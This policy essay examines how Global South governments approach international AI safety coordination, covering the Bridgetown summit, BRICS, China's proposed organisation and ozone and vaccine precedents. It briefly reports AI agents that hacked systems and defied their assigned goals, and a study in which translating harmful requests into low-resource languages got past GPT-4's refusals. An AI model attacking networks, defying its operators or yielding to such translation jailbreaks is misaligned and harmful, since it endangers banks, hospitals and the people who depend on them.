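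Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". She did not ask for an exemption, which would be of little use to a country of fewer than 300,000 people. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not meet her condition, even if it made everyone safer. A week before the General Assembly, Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asked in the Indian press whether the rest of the world could have a say if the two powers set the pace.

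Several governments talked about the gap between those with AI and those without, and did not address the question of speed. "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide," said Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh said almost the same thing the next day. Suminwa backed a proposed UN fund to build AI capacity. António Guterres had promised in July to ask the General Assembly for a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. According to Dawn's *Don’t let AI shape humanity’s future*, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, said it was "crystal clear" that the fund would be created, but she named no sum.

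Türkiye, which people only sometimes count as part of the Global South, went furthest towards binding rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said a UN convention on AI was long overdue.

On 21 September Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models. They proposed tests before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of a possible international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. Jahangir and Hendrix do not name the 22, and the number is too small to show where the South as a whole stands. Barbados, Brazil, India and Kenya joined the European Union, Australia and Canada that week in a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform, but that text is not specifically about AI, so their signatures are not evidence of their views on slowing it.

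### How much are minerals worth in the argument?

South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI to the minerals they mine. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules for AI, and paired this with a demand for beneficiation, the processing of minerals at home before export. Judith Suminwa, the Congolese prime minister, mentioned cobalt in particular. Their argument is partly about justice, since the people who bear the burdens of mining should share in the gains. They also hint that their minerals give them bargaining power.

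China has used such power to win concessions. NDTV reports that Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in missiles and drones, in return for lower American tariffs. Washington now hesitates to tighten its chip controls for fear of losing those supplies. African producers are in a weaker position. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but most of it goes to China for refining and then into batteries, so an export ban would hurt carmakers and phone companies long before it slowed an AI laboratory. South Africa has a similar problem with platinum. Lamola therefore has good reason to ask for processing and rules together, because a country that refines a metal has more control over who gets it.

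### Pakistan before and after September

Pakistan had been voicing much the same worry about gatekeeping for a year before it replied to Amodei. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. In the same speech he asked for a ban on military uses of AI without meaningful human control. Four months earlier, Pakistan had fought a short conflict with India in which, he said, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another.

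Pakistan returned to both points in November 2026. Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that Ambassador Syed Haider Shah asked for restraint in military AI and said AI systems must never target the networks that control nuclear weapons. He also wanted developing countries to help develop the technology. A Turkish account, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, reports that Shah warned states not to use technological security as a pretext to block others' access and said every state keeps its right to peaceful use.

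That language is close to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan never signed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008 but has never made one for Pakistan, so Pakistan knows that a suppliers' group can treat two neighbours differently. Its position on AI is consistent, but it also wants to keep up with India, and a limit that froze India's advantage in AI would worry it as much as one that froze America's.

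India spoke in the same November debate. Amar Ujala's *संयुक्त राष्ट्र* (2026) reports that Ambassador Parvathaneni Harish asked for human judgement over weapons, respect for national sovereignty and action against the misuse of AI by terrorists. The two rivals therefore agree on a good deal of restraint in war. Harish's last point could be awkward for India, whose developers benefit from open-weight models, because anyone who wants to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists will eventually ask for limits on what companies may release openly.

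### What the BRICS group asks for

BRICS has eleven members: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025 its leaders adopted a separate statement on governing AI in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the United Nations at the centre, respect for each state's own laws, and help for developing countries to build capacity. They accepted that AI carries risks and asked that AI governance address those risks together with the needs of the South.

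The declaration from the New Delhi summit of September 2026 is more positive about AI. The Irish Times quotes its reference to the "immense opportunity" that AI presents for growth and sustainable development. The declaration calls for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible while ensuring safety and reliability, and mentions energy efficiency, AI science and innovation, and reducing potential risks. The passage does not discuss how fast frontier AI should advance. This omission is only weak evidence that the governments oppose slowing AI, because the leaders issued the declaration at about the time Amodei published his essay and would have negotiated the text beforehand.

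Ramaphosa responded to Amodei at the summit. He backed external checks and government oversight for AI companies, and said that the world should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". He argued that human governance has to advance as fast as the technology. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan, the independent evaluators. A Southern president can support that step without accepting the condition about American leadership, because evaluators inside Anthropic do not protect anybody's lead. They would be more useful to South Africa if their findings reached its government as well as the US government.

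BRICS cannot speak for the whole Global South. China and Russia are permanent members of the Security Council, and China has more AI compute than any country except the United States. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford data centres that Ethiopia cannot. A joint BRICS text has to satisfy all of them, which is probably why it gives more prominence to access to AI than to limits on it. China would gain from Ethiopia's demands for open models, and Ethiopia would gain from China's demands for fewer restrictions on chips, so neither has a reason to object.

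### China's offer of another organisation

China also launched its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, which is the same fear of gatekeeping. The organisation is meant to help countries cooperate on AI development, align their rules and standards more closely, and narrow the gap between rich and poor.

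China is offering many of the things Bangladesh and the Congo asked for in New York. At the BRICS summit, Xi Jinping promised an open-source community, training courses, and help with developing and using language models and building smart factories. Because Chinese companies publish open-weight models, an Ethiopian ministry can adapt one to Amharic and keep it even if relations with China turn bad.

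The warning that this creates another dependency applies most to things that cannot be copied. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but a data centre needs replacement chips, a smart factory needs parts and software updates, and engineers trained on one company's systems tend to buy more of them. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models once they no longer need foreign users. An agreement between a Southern ministry and a Chinese supplier, like one with an American supplier, could be the kind of alliance between ruling groups that Quijano described.

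Depending on two suppliers is still better than depending on one. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that American officials hurried to put together a counteroffer. Egypt can now use each bid to seek better terms from the other side on price, training and local jobs. Malawi has a smaller market and no strategic asset like the Suez Canal, so it is less likely to receive two bids. A multilateral organisation might do more for Malawi than such competition if it distributed benefits by need rather than strategic value.

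A good test of the new organisation is whether its members could adopt a rule that China opposed, such as publishing safety tests of Chinese frontier models. If they could, the other members would have real power. Otherwise the organisation would be a channel for Chinese aid, which may be welcome but gives the recipients no control over how frontier AI develops. Such an agency would also not solve the problem that worried Amodei, because wider access to models does not make later models safer.

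### Why the South does not speak with one voice

Governments' positions differ according to what each has to gain or protect. India has engineers, a large market and developers with their own models, so it wants room to build. Barbados has none of these on a comparable scale and will have to live under whatever rules are made, so it asks to help write them. The Congo and South Africa have minerals. Argentina wants investment and is advertising light regulation to attract it. This explanation is incomplete, since Nigeria and Bangladesh are both populous, fairly poor countries that want more access to AI, yet only Nigeria complained of paranoia. Leaders' own politics clearly matter too, as with Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who opposes regulation of most things.

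Public opinion may push governments to seek access to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its respondents in Indonesia are more urban, educated and connected than the country as a whole, and people without internet access might answer differently. The question was also about products that people use. Someone in Jakarta can like a translation app and still want OpenAI to test its next model for another six months, and a government can likewise ask for both cheaper AI and slower development of the most advanced models.

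## How would coordination protect the most exposed states?

A minister may ask for cheaper AI for her country to use and also ask for slower development at the frontier, because she worries about what other people's systems could do to her country. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) examine that worry at length in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They expect that AI will soon do many kinds of economically valuable work at least as well as people, and argue that it will cause the most damage where state institutions are weak, wars recur and exports depend on cheap labour. They want everyone who cares about these countries to use whatever influence they have over how companies develop AI.

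The case for doing this through international agreement rests on five claims:

1. Serious AI risks cross borders.
2. Poorer states are the least able to defend themselves.
3. None of them can restrain foreign developers alone.
4. Governments acting together can.
5. The protection is worth more than the options a poorer state gives up to get it.

There is good evidence that poorer states are less able to defend themselves. It is much less certain that governments can restrain an AI company by acting together, since they have hardly tried.

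### Which dangers come from abroad?

Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation on a new scale, cultural subordination, and AI systems that act against human values, possibly causing human extinction. An international safety agreement would help with only some of these.

Coordination would do little to protect the economies of the most exposed states. Companies in rich countries have long sent telephone support and IT work to countries with lower wages, and AI may soon do much of it. If the companies bring the work home and automate it, India or the Philippines will lose export income even though no model has malfunctioned. Abungu and colleagues fear that better robots could later displace manual jobs in the same way. Testing models for dangerous capabilities would not prevent these losses, though slower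 development would give these countries more time to adjust.

Protecting people under authoritarian rule is harder, because a government that uses AI to watch its opponents may also represent the country in the negotiations. These people need protection from their own state, and a treaty their rulers helped write is unlikely to provide it.

The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks, manipulation from abroad and loss of control. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that concern had been rising since AI models hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 over computer networks, which make a bank in Bridgetown or Dhaka about as easy to reach as a company in New York.

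Small states have already suffered serious cyberattacks, although people rather than AI agents carried out the worst ones so far. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held in New York, and Bangladesh spent years trying to recover it. In 2022 a ransomware gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. If AI agents could do such work cheaply, more criminals would attempt it, and they would have reason to attack countries too small to interest a skilled gang today.

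In Myanmar, a foreign technology spread faster than local safeguards. According to Abungu and colleagues, the share of people with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. When people began using Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority, the company had very few staff who could read Burmese. But Myanmar's own military ran much of that campaign, so protecting the state would not have protected the people most at risk.

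### How unequal are the defences?

High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which contain cyberattacks and help restore systems, while low-income countries have six. Gill took these figures from the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so by this count at least 19 have no team. Low-income countries have more than 600 million people in total, or roughly 100 million per team, compared with 3 million per team in high-income countries.

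The real gap in public protection may be somewhat smaller, because counts of this kind often include teams that work for private companies, mostly in rich countries, and may miss small government teams elsewhere. Rich countries also have more computers to defend. But these factors are unlikely to explain a gap of 500 to six.

However, income is an imperfect guide to which states are most exposed. The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country. It has to defend banks, hospitals, a power grid and a tax office, much as Germany does, but with far fewer specialists to draw on. Some of the states that most need protection are therefore small islands that would not qualify for help if donors looked only at income.

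Language creates another weakness. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel on AI released a brief that stresses the value of countries testing models in their own languages. AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Andrew Wheatley, Jamaica's technology minister, said that many speech systems do not adequately recognise Caribbean English and Creole. A hurricane hotline that used such a system would fail some callers even if nobody attacked it.

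Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave a usable answer to at least one translation for 79% of the requests, compared with about 1% when they asked in English. Developers have had three years to correct this, and newer models may do much better. Still, the result shows that weak testing in Zulu endangers people who do not speak Zulu, because an attacker anywhere can use a translation program. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for testing in such languages.

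*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by a group of mostly African researchers, found that the continent had computer incident teams but no dedicated AI safety institute. The researchers proposed an African institute, a yearly African Union forum, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. African governments could begin much of this without a treaty, but they would depend on foreign developers to fix the faults they found.

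### What can one government do alone?

Some Southern governments can make a foreign technology company change its behaviour. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for ignoring its orders. X regained access to a market of more than 200 million people about six weeks later, after appointing a legal representative and paying its fines. Barbados could also block an AI company, but its market is so small that the lost sales would put little pressure on the company.

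Even Brazil's power covers only what a company does in Brazil. A judge in Brasília cannot stop a training run in Texas or recall an agent launched from another country. So the claim that no poorer state can restrain foreign developers on its own is too strong for services sold in a large market, but broadly right about how companies build their models.

Abungu also co-wrote *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, which warns against treating Southern states as spectators. Besides hosting data centres, some of these countries supply many of the people who rate a model's answers so that developers can train it to behave better. Others have engineers who could make an open-weight model more dangerous by adapting it. Governments could regulate both activities. But if Kenya alone set conditions on rating work, a company could hire people in another country or use AI for some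 of the rating. The conditions would be harder to avoid if India, Kenya and the Philippines set them together.

### What happened at Bridgetown?

Prime Minister Mia Mottley and António Guterres hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The UN expected about 150 participants, some online, while Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* gives a figure of more than 250. The organisers invited ministers, AI companies, the heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel, which was meeting in Barbados at the same time. They expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to send experts.

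Lulu Ranne represented Finland at the Bridgetown summit. By then, the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Emirati minister spoke about languages and heritage and presented her country's own Falcon models. Barbados has no comparable models, one sign that the governments at the summit had very different needs.

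One roundtable dealt with managing AI risks and the other with access, inclusion and languages. The organisers left out military uses of AI and planned no negotiated text. Gill said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems.

At the close, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing this Multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. AllAfrica lists six elements:

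- safety measures that countries adopt together;
- similar methods of testing;
- clear standards;
- a minimum of openness from developers;
- outside checks on the most advanced models;
- help for countries that could not otherwise carry out the rest.

The proposal leaves each government free to write its own rules. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, and did not assume that one model would suit everyone. If an institute in Singapore tests a system, officials in Jamaica should be able to understand the result. He also wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that this would include near misses, which are especially useful to a country with few specialists because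 it can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. Gill also suggested that governments might insure against the remaining risks.

The summit also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' text as a political appeal with no firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from the US or Chinese governments.

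As described so far, the framework would not stop a company from training or releasing a model. It would mainly help countries understand foreign models and prepare for accidents. That is worth having, but it would address weak defences much more directly than developers' conduct. Guterres went further in his closing remarks, saying that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", but he did not explain who would slow down a company whose models exceeded that capacity.

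In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. A European Union requirement of this kind could restrain even the largest developers. It could also put a small Kenyan company at a disadvantage if proving compliance were expensive, just as certification might disadvantage the middle-income exporter.

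Governments have restrained a few powerful producers for everyone's benefit before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have phased out nearly all of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of which came from companies in industrial countries. But those companies could sell substitutes, and the American government wanted an agreement. AI companies have no safer product ready to replace their best models, and President Trump called the warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

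Guterres wants governments to finish the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor can make progress at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and at the Swiss summit in June. Britain will host the G20 summit in Manchester in December 2027, just after the deadline.

### The right to say "no more"

Mottley made the firmest demand in Bridgetown. An interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether the government needed a "kill switch" for the company's models. She said yes to both, adding that it "has to be a condition of the sale" that a buyer can say "that's it. No more."

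A ministry might use a model directly, through a contractor's software, or through an agent that has passwords to several government systems, so cutting off the model could take more than cancelling a subscription. To do it within minutes, officials would need to know everywhere the model was running and be able to cancel its passwords. They would also need another way to do the work, because a hospital that relies on a model to schedule operations cannot safely turn it off without one.

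The right would cover only what Barbados buys. If an agent in another country attacked a Barbadian bank, the agent's developer might have sold nothing to Barbados, so there would be no contract to end. Cutting off the developer's models would punish the developer slightly but would not stop the attack. Mottley's demand for compensation fits that case better, but the bank would have to prove whose agent did the damage, and the developer would hold the best records. A duty to report serious incidents would make a claim much easier to bring.

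A right to stop using a model is also different from a right to keep using it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models in June 2026, those users needed protection against being cut off by someone else. A small state that depends on rented AI should want both rights. It has little power to obtain either alone, but it might do better in a group. For example, the 15 member states of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) could put the same conditions into every contract.

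### Protection without a vote

Critics of coordination can accept that the dangers are real and still object that protecting states without giving them a vote is tutelage, in which a guardian decides what is good for a ward. The word has an ugly history in international law. In 1919, the League of Nations Covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under other powers on the grounds that their inhabitants could not yet stand by themselves, and declared that "the tutelage of such peoples should be entrusted to advanced nations". South Africa received what is now Namibia on those terms and did not leave until 1990.

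In September, Guterres said that the countries with "the highest capacity in the frontiers of AI" should contact one another and agree on common guardrails. He hoped a summit with "everybody on board" would follow. It makes sense to start with the governments that can restrain the leading companies, but they might settle most of the terms before the others arrive.

Supporters of coordination can reply that limits on frontier companies restrain the powerful states that would act as guardians. The League of Nations mandate system gave South Africa power over Namibia, whereas a rule that OpenAI must test its models before release gives nobody power over Barbados. If the United States and China agreed to prevent their companies from building uncontrollable systems, every other country would be safer, and few would refuse that benefit just because they had no vote on it. This is a good reply for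 limits that apply only at the frontier, but it fails for rules that also restrict what latecomers can train or buy.

Giving exposed states a vote can also help protect them. Suppose a new model can find flaws in banking software, and its developer delays the public release for 90 days while banks repair their systems. Large American banks might need 60 days, while a small bank in Malawi might need 300. American regulators could honestly conclude that 90 days was enough, because it would be enough for the banks they supervise. A Malawian official with a vote would have reason to object, and would know about the longer repair time that the others had overlooked. Even well-meaning states with strong defences will tend to accept risks that are too high for states with weak ones.

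Caribbean politicians make a similar point. SKN Pulse's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hanley, acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, told the General Assembly in September that developing countries must not be confined to consuming technology designed and governed elsewhere. In Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026), Alicia Todd, the head of ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments in the Americas, says that the divide is no longer about access. "We're all getting access to these technologies," she argues, and what matters is influence over how they are developed and governed. Everyone may have access to free chatbots, but not to the strongest cyber-defence tools.

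Wheatley proposes that small states negotiate together, since one CARICOM position would have more influence than 15 separate ones. This would also save staff, because one good technical team could follow negotiations that none of the 15 governments could cover alone. Joint negotiation would work less well where members disagreed, for example if one island wanted to attract data centres and another wanted strict limits on them.

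Poorer states also have some power to withhold consent. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* points to two earlier disputes in which the South's view shaped the rules. In climate talks, many governments argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and in patent disputes they argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property. Abungu and his co-authors ask what would happen if the same governments decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development. An agreement that needs broad support could then fail, which gives the leading states a practical reason to share decisions.

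### Do distant risks displace present harms?

Another objection is that governments have limited time and money, so each official who studies loss of control is one fewer working on biased welfare systems or online fraud. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these governments' time and money, which makes it difficult for them to prepare for AI at all.

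However, some of the work overlaps. An incident team that can restore a hospital's records after an ordinary ransomware attack would also be needed after an attack by an AI agent. People who test models in Kiswahili can look for both dangerous medical mistranslations and ways around a model's safeguards. A government that started with these tasks would benefit even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

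The overlap does not extend to more specialised work, such as checking whether a frontier model can deceive its developers. A low-income country has no reason to pay for this, and a fair agreement would leave the cost to the companies and states that create the risk. The country might still want to send one or two scientists, since it would otherwise have to take the results on trust.

Bridgetown offers some evidence against the objection. Half of the roundtables dealt with access, inclusion and language, and Gill told Goldberg that AI risks "do not arise only at the frontier". According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish transport ministry said the main message was that AI development should be well governed and centred on people, with more attention to sharing the benefits. The Finnish government had called for control of frontier models, so it would probably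 have summarised the day differently if distant risks had crowded out everything else.

Out of diplomatic caution, the organisers excluded military AI, a present harm and one of the dangers that matter most in countries at war. Abungu and colleagues note that Africa had around 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020. Despite the exclusion, Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons and said it was "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill. Governments negotiating on such weapons in Geneva had just extended their talks until 2028.

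### When does a state without a frontier developer gain?

Whether the protection is worth what states give up for it depends largely on how strictly an agreement limits training and whether it guarantees access to defensive tools. A high limit, set near the current frontier, would restrain only the leading companies, whereas a low limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, would also stop medium-sized developers. Defensive tools include the models that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to selected organisations for finding and repairing software weaknesses.

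Take a hypothetical country with an economy of $20 billion a year. It has no frontier developer, but one local company is training a medium-sized model in the national language. Without any agreement, attacks that use AI cost the country $200 million a year. The other figures are also invented:

- The high limit cuts losses from attacks by 10%, because criminals can still use existing models. It costs the country $10 million a year, because better foreign models arrive later.
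- The low limit cuts losses by 30%, because fewer new models of any size reach criminals. It costs $80 million a year, because the local company has to stop training and the models that clinics and offices use hardly improve.
- Defensive tools cut whatever losses remain by 40%.

For example, a high limit saves $20 million and leaves losses of $180 million. Defensive tools then save 40% of the remaining losses, or $72 million. After the cost of $10 million, the country gains $82 million a year.

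| | No guaranteed tools | Guaranteed tools |
|---|---|---|
| **High limit** | gains $10 million | gains $82 million |
| **Low limit** | loses $20 million | gains $36 million |

The country does best with a high limit and guaranteed tools. It loses only if it accepts a low limit and receives no tools, which is the bargain critics of a closed club fear.

These results leave out catastrophe, the main reason for proposing a low limit. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the country ten years of output, or $200 billion, which is a low estimate for an event that might kill most of its people. The low limit without tools would then break even if it reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000. With tools in both cases, the low limit would be better than the high one if it reduced the yearly chance by about one in 4,300 more than the high limit did. Researchers who fear superintelligence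 believe the risk is far greater than this. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that a limit on computation would not reduce it, should prefer the high limit.

Defensive tools would help on either view, but only if people in the country could use them. If a shortage of specialists meant that the tools cut the remaining losses by 10% instead of 40%, the country would gain $28 million under the high limit and lose $6 million under the low limit. A low-income country without an incident response team could easily be in that position, so a guarantee of access would need to include training and staff.

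The tools would also give the country a reason to sign. A high limit restrains companies elsewhere, so the country would gain its $10 million a year whether it joined or not. Guaranteed tools would add $72 million, and the leading states could reserve them for members. With a low limit and no tools, the country would do better to stay outside and let its local company continue. The leading states would then probably need to withhold chips or threaten trade penalties to make it join.

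## What terms would answer the charge of a closed club?

Better terms could persuade states to join a safety agreement without threats over chips or trade. The critics' complaints suggest five tests for a draft treaty:

1. Who votes? The treaty fails if the leading states can change its limits, or the technical standards behind them, against the wishes of most other members.
2. Who is restricted? It fails if its first binding limits fall on the countries that are behind.
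3. Who pays? It fails if poor states must cover the cost of a danger that others create, or if the help they receive depends on donors' goodwill.
4. What access does it guarantee? It fails if a member cannot tell what it will receive, by when, and who could take it away.
5. Can a latecomer's rank change? It fails if a country can rise only with the permission of those already at the top. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fails here because it fixed ranks by date.

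Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, propose four tests: who receives the benefits of AI, who bears the costs, who has a voice in standards, and whether poorer countries build capacity. They do not ask about restrictions or rank, probably because their subject is a fair share of the AI economy rather than a treaty that limits training. But their capacity test adds to a guarantee of access, since a health ministry may have the right to use a model but nobody who can install it. Access should therefore count only if people in the country can use the model.

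Effoduh and colleagues regard closing the AI divide as a legal duty, not charity, under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The United States, which has the most AI compute, signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not bound by that duty. A new agreement would have to create its own obligations.

### How the ozone treaty shared the burden

Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol of 1987 "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history". The treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

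Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year, roughly a quarter of American consumption at the time. After governments tightened the schedule, industrial countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from a few essential uses. The grace period gave neither group a permanent privilege, because both ultimately had to phase out CFCs.

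China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and they objected to paying for expensive substitutes when richer countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. Their growth could have cancelled much of other countries' cuts in CFCs, so the industrial countries needed them to join. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, for example, the fund can pay for that equipment but not for a larger factory. Industrial countries contribute according to the UN's scale of dues. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since received more than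 $4 billion.

Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other. The London meeting adopted the same double majority for decisions to tighten the limits. Under the original text, the countries voting for a change had to account for at least half of all consumption, which let the largest users block it. Tighter limits adopted this way bind every member without further ratification. An AI treaty's limits would need frequent revision, and this rule would let members revise them without leaving the decisions to the countries leading in AI.

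The protocol also recognises that developing countries can comply only if the promised money and technology arrive. A country that has not received them can notify the other members, who must decide what to do, and nobody can start proceedings against it in the meantime. The technology was harder to obtain than the money. Indian companies complained that foreign owners of the patents on one substitute asked far too much for a licence.

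Fair terms were only part of the reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. It also banned trade in CFCs with non-members, which put pressure on any country that imported them. The trade penalties in the AI certification scheme therefore do not in themselves make it a closed club. They are much easier to defend when the countries under pressure have half the votes and someone else pays for compliance.

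Latecomers in AI have less bargaining power than China and India had in the 1990 ozone treaty talks. Those two could make CFCs themselves, whereas few countries can train a frontier model without American chips. The leading AI states may offer good terms to India, which has engineers and a huge market, but see no need to offer them to Malawi. The ozone treaty gave India and Malawi the same grace period and access to the same fund, so small countries gained from what the large ones had won.

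### Why Covax delivered late

Covax shows how equal access can fail even when nearly everyone endorses it. Gavi, the World Health Organization and CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemics, set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the world. Donors would pay for 92 poorer economies, while richer participants would pay for themselves. They planned to cover 20% of every country's population before giving any country more, and to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

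Covax aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but by then it had delivered a little over 900 million. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were already giving third doses. Covax came close to 2 billion only by the end of 2023, when it closed. It still did a great deal of good, since it supplied most of the vaccine that many low-income countries received, but much of that vaccine arrived after the worst waves.

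Lack of money explains only part of the delay. Covax had raised $2.4 billion for the poorer economies by the end of 2020, but rich governments had already signed contracts for most of the early supply. Covax also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the country stopped exporting vaccines for about half a year. Covax came to depend on donated doses, some of which arrived too close to their expiry date to use. Its rules did not stop participants from buying doses elsewhere to get them sooner.

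AI access could fail in the same way. A company short of computing power will serve its best-paying customers first, and its government can stop foreign sales, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A promise of "affordable access" protects against neither. A stronger term would reserve a fixed share of each leading company's capacity and forbid the company's government from withdrawing it except for a stated danger, with a right of appeal. The largest American technology companies will spend $670 billion on compute in a year, and one per cent of that would be $6.7 billion.

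Unlike vaccines, AI models can be copied at almost no cost. Once a ministry has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withhold further copies from it. For models that are safe to release, a right to download is therefore worth more than a place in a queue for access.

The table applies the five tests to both precedents and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

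| Test | Montreal Protocol | Covax | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | Changes to limits need a majority of both groups | Gavi's board, on which recipient governments held a minority of seats | The United States and China, until they admit others |
| Who is restricted? | Industrial countries first | Nobody, including those who jumped the queue | Everyone at once, but the leaders keep the models they have |
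| Who pays? | Industrial countries, on a fixed scale | Donors, as they choose | Executive Council members pay the regular budget |
| What access? | Money for substitutes, with disputes over patents | Doses for 20% of people, mostly late | Chips from other members, but no right to use their models |
| Can rank change? | Everyone ends at zero | Poorer economies stayed dependent on outside suppliers | Only if the United States and China agree |

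### What would differentiated responsibilities mean for AI?

The Southern civil-society networks want AI rules to follow the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Governments adopted it at the Rio Earth Summit of 1992 and wrote it into the UN climate convention, under which the industrialised countries listed in an annex should act first. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set binding emissions cuts for those countries only.

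The fixed list became outdated. Before the Kyoto negotiations ended, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. About ten years later, China overtook the United States as the largest emitter and still had no binding target. Singapore and Qatar, two of the richest countries in the world, were also still classed as developing. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, and the principle remains in a looser form. In 2009, rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but according to the OECD, they first reached that sum in 2022.

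An AI agreement could easily apply the principle to payments. If states paid for a $3 billion fund in proportion to their AI supercomputing power in March 2025, the United States would owe about $2.25 billion, China $450 million and everyone else together $300 million. On the UN's scale of dues, which follows national income, the United States would owe about $660 million and China $600 million. The compute formula fits the idea that those who create a risk should pay for it. But it would also charge the United States, which already rejects global governance, more than three times as much as the UN scale would.

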